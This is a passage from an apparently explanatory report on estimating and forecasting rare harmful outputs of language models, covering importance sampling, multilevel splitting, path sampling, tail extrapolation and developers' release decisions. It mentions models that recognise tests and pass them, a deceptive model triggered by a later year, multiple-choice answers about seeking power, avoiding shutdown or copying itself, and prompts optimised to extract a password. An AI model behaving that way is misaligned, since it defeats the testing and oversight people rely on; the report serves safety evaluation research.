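More tests of the same kind can raise confidence in a model's safety only up to a limit. Suppose a developer is 90 percent confident that its model is safe. It sees a 5 percent chance that the model is unsafe and behaves the same in tests as in use, and another 5 percent chance that the model is unsafe but recognises every test and passes it. A long enough series of tests without a failure can rule out the first possibility but not the second, so the developer's confidence can rise only towards 90/95, or 94.7 percent. To become more confident than that, the developer would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside the model about why it behaves as it does.

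## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Showing by plain testing that a failure rate is very low takes a great many tests without a failure, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand answers. Most of their methods make failures more common during the test and then adjust the estimate to correct for this.

### Asking the same question again

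Safety tests usually put each harmful query to a model only once or a few times, but a model that refuses once may comply when asked again. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries from Llama-3.1-8B and four other safety-trained models, without using jailbreaks.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer when the model always chose the likeliest next word | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
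|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each query is sampled once, and Phi-4 looks only slightly safer. Repeated sampling shows a large gap between Phi-4 and the other two. It also increases the number of queries to which Olmo-3-7B gives a harmful answer from one to 56.

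A small language model graded the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of queries would have at least one false alarm. For Olmo-3-7B, the false-alarm rate was at most about one in 50,000 answers, even if every reported failure was a mistake. The rate may have been higher for other models. The threshold for harm was also fairly low. One Llama-3.1-8B answer that counted as harmful contained a warning that forging a passport is illegal, followed by a list of general steps.

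A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. If this is one in 10,000, an ordinary user who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but an attacker whose program asks 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer would need about a million answers to the query to estimate this probability by plain sampling with a typical error of 10 percent of its value.

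### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a distribution where the event is common and reweighting the results. Angell and colleagues use a less safe variant of the model to write the answers, because it complies more often and so produces harmful answers in fewer samples. Counting these answers equally would overstate the original model's elicitation probability, so the researchers weight each one by the ratio of the original model's probability of writing it to the variant's.

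Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives the answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the variant does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers:

elicitation probability = sum over all answers of *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

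elicitation probability = sum over all answers of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

This is the average of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over answers that the variant writes. The developer can therefore draw *k* answers from the variant, give each harmful one the weight *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), give each harmless one zero, and average:

estimate = (1/*k*) × sum of the weights of the harmful answers

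The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. The second equation shows that each sampled answer's expected contribution equals the elicitation probability, so the average of *k* contributions has the same expected value. This requires only that the variant has some chance of writing every harmful answer the original model could write.

The developer can calculate the weights exactly just by running each answer through both models. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

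In an invented example, the original model can answer a query harmfully in just two ways, bluntly or as a piece of fiction:

| Answer | Probability from the original model | Probability from the variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful, as fiction | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.55 | counts as zero |

The true elicitation probability is 0.0001. A hundred answers from the original model would contain no failure 99 percent of the time. A hundred from the variant would contain about five blunt harmful answers and 40 fictional ones:

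(5 × 0.0004 + 40 × 0.0002) / 100 = 0.0001

To get a typical error of 10 percent, the developer would need about 140 answers from the variant, compared with a million from the original model.

Real variants match the original much less closely. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They tested the method on the harmful queries and on innocent questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts. The method helped more with flattery, which was rarer than made-up facts.

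An ideal variant would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every answer would then have the same weight, equal to the elicitation probability, so one sample would be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build this variant without already knowing that probability. A variant that is too unsafe fails constantly, but in ways that the original model seldom would, so the weights vary widely. The researchers therefore compared variants on a tenth of the queries and chose the one that seemed closest to the ideal.

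The estimates for harmful queries were checked against 10,000 plain samples per query, leaving out queries for which those samples contained no failure. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000. For one query to Phi-4, the method estimated an elicitation probability of five in a trillion. Plain sampling would take about 200 billion answers to produce one such failure, so nobody can confirm the figure that way.

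### Failures that the variant misses

The main danger is that the variant rarely produces one of the original model's kinds of failure. Suppose another variant gives the blunt harmful answer 40 percent of the time but the fictional one only once in a million, so the fictional answer has a weight of 80. In 999 out of 1,000 runs of 1,000 answers each, the fictional answer never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining run it appears once, and the estimate is about 0.08, 800 times too high. The average over all the runs is still 0.0001, so the method is unbiased, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

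Repeating the test a few times would not reveal the problem, because nearly all the runs would agree. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, stress that the observed weights cannot prove that the samples cover every route to a failure. The weights can look reassuringly similar because the samples missed the answers that would have had enormous weights.

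A developer can prevent the wild overestimates by drawing half the answers from the original model and calculating the weights for the mixture, so that no weight exceeds 2. If no failure appears in *n* answers, the half from the original model still supports an upper bound of about 6/*n* on the probability of failure. A run that uses only the variant supports no such bound, because the original model may fail in ways the variant does not. But the mixture can still miss failures. In the example, it has only about a 4 percent chance of producing the fictional answer in 1,000 samples.

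Grading errors can also distort the estimate more than they would in plain testing. With the variant in the table, a typical refusal has a weight of about 1.8 (0.9999 / 0.55). If the grader mistook one refusal among 500 samples for a harmful answer, the error would add 0.0036 to the estimate, 36 times the true value. People should therefore check the answers graded as harmful that have the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

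Estimates can also miss failures when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, set up two methods that make failures more common, including the one by Angell and colleagues, to find stories above a set toxicity score. They then lowered the score that counted as toxic and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the true rate was about 290 in a million, but both methods underestimated it by about 60 percent. A developer that broadens its definition of a failure after testing should draw new samples.

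### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it is harmful. The model's failure rate is the average of this probability over all the queries users send. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, or that one query in a million always gets one. Sampling many answers to the same query can reveal failures in the first case, but in the second it works only if the tester happens to include a query that triggers the failure.

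The average failure rate often depends on a few dangerous queries. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the last has a probability of 1 percent. The average failure rate is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the last query. A developer who measured the other 999 perfectly but missed that one would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 1,000.

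Angell and colleagues measured the effect of innocent rewording by having another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in eight million for a query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28 percent for one of its rewordings. The researchers checked such differences on 100 queries by plain sampling, with 100 answers to each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original queries and to 61 percent of the rewordings with the highest estimates. Importance sampling can measure each wording with little compute, but a developer still has to choose which wordings to test or forecast the risk from untested ones.

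Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced low-probability estimation for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They had the model always choose the most likely next token, so its output depended only on the input, and asked how often a random input would make it choose a particular token. With very small models, they could run about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions and count how often this happened.

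Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the target token and then reweight them, as in importance sampling. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. It splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

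Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested these methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input and so estimated the probability as zero. QLD avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

### Approaching a failure in stages

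Parulekar and Liu proposed an alternative based on multilevel splitting, which divides one very rare event into several more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the result of nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. If a program can estimate each chance from a few thousand samples, it can multiply the estimates to get the probability of the rare event, without having to sample until that event occurs.

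The program starts with activations typical of the inputs and scores each by how close the model is to choosing the target token. It discards those with low scores, replaces them with copies of the rest, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the new minimum. It repeats this until the model would choose the target token, then multiplies together the shares of activations kept at each stage.

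To move the copies, the program needs a measure of which activations are plausible, so the researchers fitted a simplified probability distribution to real activations. If the tail of this distribution is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and the method greatly underestimated the probabilities of some of the rarest tokens. It can also reach activations that no actual text would produce, and more sampling would not fix either problem.

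Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to rare outputs using weighted ensembles, a technique that began in molecular simulation. Their method doesn't need a less safe variant of the original model. The model starts many answers at once, and at set points a program copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure and drops some of the others.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look suspicious. The program replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It cuts the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 0.98. The model then finishes all 100 answers. If five of the copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

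Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the program groups the answers. Poor grouping only makes the estimate vary more. Because the model generates every answer in its usual way, a developer can reuse the samples if the definition of a failure changes. In the test with lower toxicity thresholds, the best versions gave estimates within about 3 percent of the reference rates.

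The gains in efficiency were modest. For one story opening, the small model TinyStories-33M wrote a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 attempts. Plain sampling needed 2.16 times as many samples as the best version of the method. A version that grouped the answers using only the toxicity of the unfinished text did worse than plain sampling, probably because a story's first few words seldom indicate whether it will become toxic. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the rate itself.

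The same experiment casts doubt on how far the gains from importance sampling carry over to other tasks. The method by Angell and colleagues was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling, judging by the spread of its results, although a rival team had set it up. The reference rate is also uncertain. It comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million and has a typical error of about 28 percent, so differences of a few percentage points between methods mean little.

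*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses path sampling, a method from physics and chemistry. A program cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours an unusual feature. Over many thousands of steps, the texts become increasingly unusual. The researchers repeat this with several strengths of preference for the feature, then combine the results and correct for the preferences.

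The researchers tested path sampling on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often its stories would be very hard to read. Path sampling produced stories at levels of difficulty that plain sampling never reached with about the same number of generated tokens. Some of the most extreme stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. For some of the rarest levels, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by nearly 100%. The researchers think the estimates are probably still of the right order of magnitude.

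Path sampling in this form needs only the model's completed texts, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model whose weights they can't see. But each new text resembles the one before, so the program may never reach a very different kind of failure. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities. It worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

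### Training the variant

Yang and colleagues propose iterative unalignment, a form of importance sampling that trains a variant of the original model in many small steps. Each step makes the chosen event more likely but penalises the variant for moving away from the original model. The method increases the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven, so that the variant doesn't concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the event.

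The method by Angell and colleagues starts from examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a variant of the model with a signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely, even if it has not yet happened. The signal need not match the failure exactly. If it also rewards harmless answers, the variant wastes some samples. If it misses some of the ways the failure can happen, the variant may never learn them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

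The tests covered 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. Their probabilities are easy to verify because the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The researchers could add up the chosen word's probabilities across many ordinary texts to calculate its true rate precisely, even if the word never appeared.

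In tests on GPT-2 Small, some words had a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token text. Estimating such a probability to within a factor of ten, 95 percent of the time, took about 1,100 samples from the variant. Plain sampling would have taken about 92 million. Training the variant takes another 38,400 texts for each event. Even counting those texts, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for words this rare.

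For more common events, the training takes more compute than it saves. The words "the", "was" and "and" appeared in that order in about one in 390 texts, and for this event the method used about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. With other sets of three words in a fixed order, it used less compute than plain sampling only for events rarer than roughly one in 10,000. It did less well when the three words could come in any order, because the variant had to cover more ways the event could happen, and a harmful behaviour can take far more forms than three words can.

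| Method | What varies | Events tested | Lowest rate checked | Models | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe variant (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | About 1 in 10,000 | Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi models | Usually too low if the variant misses a kind of failure |
| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | A chosen next token | 1 in a billion | Models with 1, 2 and 4 layers | Too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
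| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | A chosen next token | 1 in a billion | Models with 1, 2 and 4 layers | Far too low for some tokens |
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | Outputs | Toxic stories, harmful answers | About 1 in 80,000 | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Unbiased, but results vary widely |
| Path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs | Hard-to-read or improbable stories | About 1 in 100,000, in a later test | TinyStories-8M, later GPT-2 Small | Rarest estimates change with longer runs |
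| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | Chosen words, profanity | 1 in a billion | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Usually too low if the training signal misses a route |

Researchers chose the events with the lowest rates in the table because they could find the true probability of those events. For actual harmful answers, they have checked the methods only down to rates of about one in 10,000, while a strict limit on catastrophes might require one in 100 million.

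### Scoring the estimates

Which method ranks best depends partly on how researchers score errors. A common score is the squared relative error, which is 81 for an estimate ten times too high and 9,801 for one 100 times too high, but only 1 for an estimate of zero. A method that always returned zero would therefore beat one that was often ten times too high, although it would be worthless for a safety decision.

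Yang and colleagues measure errors in factors of ten instead. An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both have an error of 1, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. They report the error that 95 percent of estimates stay within. For GPT-2 Small and words rarer than one in 10 million, this error averaged 1.17 with 128 samples after training, or a factor of about 15. A developer could use such an estimate to tell a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show that a model is just below a limit.

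Underestimating a catastrophe is usually worse than overestimating it, and Parulekar and Liu designed a score that can reflect this. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*:

loss = the integral from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*) / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*

The small number ε (epsilon) keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α (alpha) sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5 and ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low gives the same loss as one ten times too high. When α is 2, the estimate that is too low gives almost five times the loss, and if both estimates are off by a factor of 1,000, it gives about 170 times the loss. Researchers call the loss a proper score because it is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability, so evaluators who report something other than their best estimate should expect a higher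 loss.

The ranking of the methods changed with α. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat QLD on the models with one and four layers and roughly tied with it on the model with two. At α = 2, QLD did best because its estimates were seldom far too low. The reference rates for the rarest tokens were uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a typical error of 48 percent.

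A developer who wants a safety margin would do better to use the most accurate method available and add an explicit margin than to choose QLD for its overestimates. Nobody chose the size of those overestimates, and it varies with how rare the event is.

### Undefined failures and long tasks

All these methods need a definition of the failure, such as a grader, a score or a list of words, before sampling begins. They therefore cannot estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has described, such as a new way of gaming tasks. Unusual answers from a variant may give testers ideas about what else to look for.

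None of these studies has estimated how often a long task by an AI agent ends in catastrophe, either. Their tests used short texts or single answers, and Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before they reply. Long tasks are difficult for importance sampling because an answer's weight is the product of one factor per token. Suppose the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by about 10 percent, in either direction at random. The weights of 50-token answers then typically vary by a factor of about 2, but those of 10,000-token tasks vary by a factor of about 22,000, so a few samples would dominate the estimate.

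Weighted ensembles avoid these ratios, but they need a sign of which unfinished tasks are likely to end in failure. There may be no such sign if an agent works normally for hours and then deletes a database in one step. Yang and colleagues suggest training a variant on a necessary part of the failure, such as issuing a delete command, even if the failure also requires the agent to have gained special permissions. They have not tested this on real agents, and the estimate would exclude any failure that happened without the expected command.

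An agent's results also depend on websites, other programs and people. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by adding a simulated user, but have not tried it. A simulation of an agent's whole environment would have to include rare situations, such as badly configured systems, as often as they occur in reality.

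## Forecasting failures at the scale of deployment

A developer that has measured the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 queries still doesn't know what will happen when users send a billion others. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise along a predictable curve as the set grows. They proposed measuring the start of the curve on a small set, while the model still refuses almost every time, and extrapolating to the number of queries expected in deployment.

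### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

The method starts by converting each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, one in a thousand gives −1.9, and one in two gives 0.4. Scores have no upper limit, so a forecast score can keep rising and still correspond to a probability below 1.

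The developer then ranks the queries by score. With 1,000 evaluation queries, about one new query in 1,000 should score above the highest result, about two in 1,000 above the second highest, and so on. Writing *S* for the share of queries above a given score, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln *S* = *a* × score + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. In a deployment with *n* queries, the highest score should be close to *Q*, the score that one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, and ln(1/*n*) equals −ln *n*, so:

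−ln *n* = *a* × *Q* + *b*

*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The paper prints the last line with a minus sign before *b*, apparently by mistake. Converting the score back into a probability gives:

−ln(highest elicitation probability) = e^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

With a slope of −3, a thousandfold increase in queries divides the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by 10. If the highest probability among 1,000 test queries is 0.001, its negative natural logarithm is 6.9. Among a million queries in deployment, this falls to 0.69, so the most effective query succeeds about half the time.

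The table starts from the same test result and shows how much the forecast depends on the slope, which the developer has to estimate from only ten points.

| Slope | Highest probability among 10,000 queries | Among 1 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11 percent | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| −3 | 4 percent | 50 percent | 93 percent |
| −5 | 1.3 percent | 18 percent | 65 percent |
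| −10 | 0.4 percent | 3 percent | 18 percent |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to its central theorem, the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution as the sample grows. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln *S* is nearly a straight line at high scores.

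Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to follow the Gumbel type, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight over a thousandfold extrapolation. Normally distributed scores also lead to a Gumbel distribution, but their line keeps bending downwards.

### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

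A developer can use the fitted line to forecast several quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries, which matters most when attackers can share and repeat a successful query. Another is behaviour frequency, the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen level. In the example with a slope of −3, about one query in a million gets a harmful answer at least half the time.

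Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. It can be high even when no single query reliably produces a harmful answer, as in the earlier example of a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. But aggregate risk can't exceed 100 percent, so it is nearly the same for a deployment with five expected failures as for one with five million. To calculate expected harm, a developer needs the expected number of failures.

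### Accuracy in the original tests

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries. They calculated how likely four Claude models from 2024 were to answer with one particular sentence of dangerous information. Two of the models had no safety training. They divided the queries into sets of 100 to 1,000 for evaluation and sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment.

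The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. By comparison, forecasts from a log-normal distribution, which uses the average and spread of all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time. Typical queries evidently provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

Another experiment concerned misaligned actions. The researchers gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table shows the average errors as factors, so 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

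| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned answers, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

Although 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of 47, so the remaining forecasts must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. Many of those misses probably matter little, since a developer seldom needs to know whether the most effective query works once in a billion tries or once in a trillion. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error, from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000.

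The probability that a model outputs one fixed sentence is a poor estimate of the probability that it gives any useful answer. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. In some cases, at least one deployment query succeeded more than half the time although no evaluation query had. The method correctly forecast 75 percent of these cases.

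None of these tests extrapolated more than about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. That is true of the graph, but a developer who extrapolates from 1,000 queries to a billion assumes the line stays straight over a range a thousand times wider than anyone has checked.

### Forecasts from importance sampling

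Sampling enough answers to measure each elicitation probability is expensive, which is why the main tests used a fixed sentence. Better estimates of rare events could supply the inputs instead, as Parulekar and Liu also suggest. Angell and colleagues tried this with their importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 rewordings of harmful queries. They put a random 30 percent in an evaluation set and treated the rest as unseen deployment queries. If *F* is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability at or below some level, then:

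chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds the level = 1 − *F*^*n*

If one evaluation query in 1,000 exceeds a given level, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will. The forecasts closely matched the results on unseen queries.

This was an easier test than the one by Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and with 25 rewordings of each query, nearly every original query had versions in both. The formula can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If no evaluation query exceeds the level, *F* is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however many queries users send. To forecast anything worse, a developer has to extrapolate the tail beyond the evaluation data, as the fitted line does.

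A developer also needs many versions of each query, because innocent rewording affects other models much as it does Llama-3.1-8B. One Phi-4 query had an estimated elicitation probability of five in a trillion, and its most harmful rewording raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. When the worst rewording replaced each original query, the share of queries with at least one harmful answer in 100 samples rose from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4. An evaluation set with one wording per topic would miss most of this variation and could lead the developer to greatly underestimate the tail risk.

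### An independent test with larger errors

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method by Jones and colleagues on 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It used the method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no consistent trend as models got larger.

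These figures overstate the error a careful developer should expect. The evaluation sets contained only 44 prompts, less than half the number in the smallest sets used by Jones and colleagues, and each factor comes from the least favourable deployment size. An offensive first word is also far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, the prompts came from real users, and the forecasts underestimated the risk.

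A forecast can be too low because the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. A program had optimised 0.32 percent of the prompts to extract the password. A set of 44 evaluation prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. A forecast line fitted to such an evaluation set describes only the ordinary prompts, and a better fitting method cannot recover the missing information.

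Other errors make forecasts too high. Fitting ten points in this way does so on average, even if the tail is perfectly straight. The average forecast for a deployment 100 times as large as the evaluation set would be right for a deployment about 460 times as large. This may be why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. Forecasts also tend to be too high when the score has a maximum, as the length of an answer does, because the fitted line continues past it.

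A developer can't apply a standard correction, because the forecasts can be too low or too high. In tests with Qwen3-0.6B and a similar measure of offensive words, each deployment was ten times larger than the evaluation set. The average forecast was too low when the evaluation set had 1,000 prompts and too high when it had 5,000 or 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow a straight line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. A gentler version for toxic prompts reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, after an earlier attempt had left models replying mostly with asterisks. Training without a constraint against raising the risk improved the forecast but raised the highest leak probability from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent, so a model whose failures are easier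 to forecast can be less safe.

### When users send different queries

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. A developer can't verify that the distributions are the same just by checking that the two sets of queries look alike. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail.

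They also derive a correction for limited differences between the evaluation set and deployment. If high-scoring queries may be up to ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation set, the developer forecasts for ten times as many queries. In the example with a slope of −3, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 23 to 50 percent.

Attackers can easily exceed such a margin. An attacker who finds a query that only one user in a million would have written, and then sends nothing else, makes that query a million times as common in their own traffic. The forecast of worst-query risk could still be useful, because it estimates how well the worst query works regardless of how often people send it. But it covers only queries that the original distribution would produce in the expected number of attempts, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may find others.

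The model may also behave differently under new conditions. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The elicitation probabilities of queries from 2026 could all be very low and form a perfectly straight tail, and the forecast would still not predict the change in behavior.

Any estimated probability depends on where the queries come from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts by a fixed random procedure and estimated how often models responded with extremely long or repetitive text. The estimates changed substantially when they changed the procedure. They recommend comparing models with the same procedure and warn that the results do not show how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

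### Comparisons with real use

The best evidence on whether past queries resemble future ones comes from Williams and colleagues, who had new models continue conversations that users had started with earlier models. They counted failures without extrapolating a tail, so their results test the assumption about queries but not the straight-line extrapolation. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time.

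For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. They did better than this assumption for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least that much. The previous model's rates may be enough when little has changed, but a developer can't know in advance how much has changed.

The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which separated errors caused by changes in users' queries from those caused by an unrealistic simulation. Most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. If the simulation had reproduced the real software exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of only 2.4, compared with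 1.75 for recent data. Ordinary users' queries therefore seem stable enough for forecasting common failures, though Williams and colleagues caution that this might not hold if a new model can do very different things.

They also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. A developer could combine the two approaches by estimating elicitation probabilities for a million realistic conversations and then extrapolating the tail to a billion. To save compute, it could stop sampling early from conversations that are clearly not among the riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest. No published study appears to have compared an extrapolated forecast of a rare and severe failure with what later happened in real use.

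### Deciding with a forecast that may be wrong tenfold

A tenfold error matters only if it could change the decision. In the release example, full release had the highest expected value if the true probability of catastrophe was less than about 2.2 times the estimate, and restricted release had the highest if it was between 2.2 and 30 times the estimate. If the estimate may be ten times too high or too low, the developer can rule out withholding the model but can't choose between the two kinds of release without further judgement.

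The developer can make that judgement by averaging the possible probabilities, as before. If the estimate is equally likely to be right, ten times too high or ten times too low, the average is 3.7 times the estimate. Full release is then worth 26 units and restricted release about 53, so the developer should restrict the release. Rarer but larger errors can have the same effect. If the estimate were exactly right 98 percent of the time and 246 times too low otherwise, the average would be 5.9 times the estimate.

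A developer with a fixed risk threshold could require forecasts to be no more than a tenth of it, but this margin would still be too small fairly often. In the tests of worst-query risk, 28 percent of forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten. If about a third of those were too low, the same share as among all forecasts, nearly one forecast in ten would underestimate the risk by more than the margin allows.

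Forecasts are more reliable for detecting large differences than for estimating exact levels. Jones and colleagues used them to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time overall, but 79 percent of the time when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. A developer could similarly use forecasts to decide which dangerous topics need stronger safeguards first.

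The developer can also update the forecast after release and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. In the example with a slope of −3, the highest elicitation probability reaches 5 percent after about 12,000 queries. After the initial test, the developer would have about 11 days to respond at 1,000 relevant queries a day in a restricted release, or about 16 minutes at a million a day.

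## How AI laboratories have decided

AI laboratories mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds and written arguments, and seldom on a stated probability of catastrophe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in every company policy it covered. The policies leave a lot to judgement, so a company's decisions can reveal more than its policy about how much risk it accepts. Anthropic has published long accounts of its reasoning, which makes its decisions easier to compare with its policy.

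### Anthropic's change of criterion

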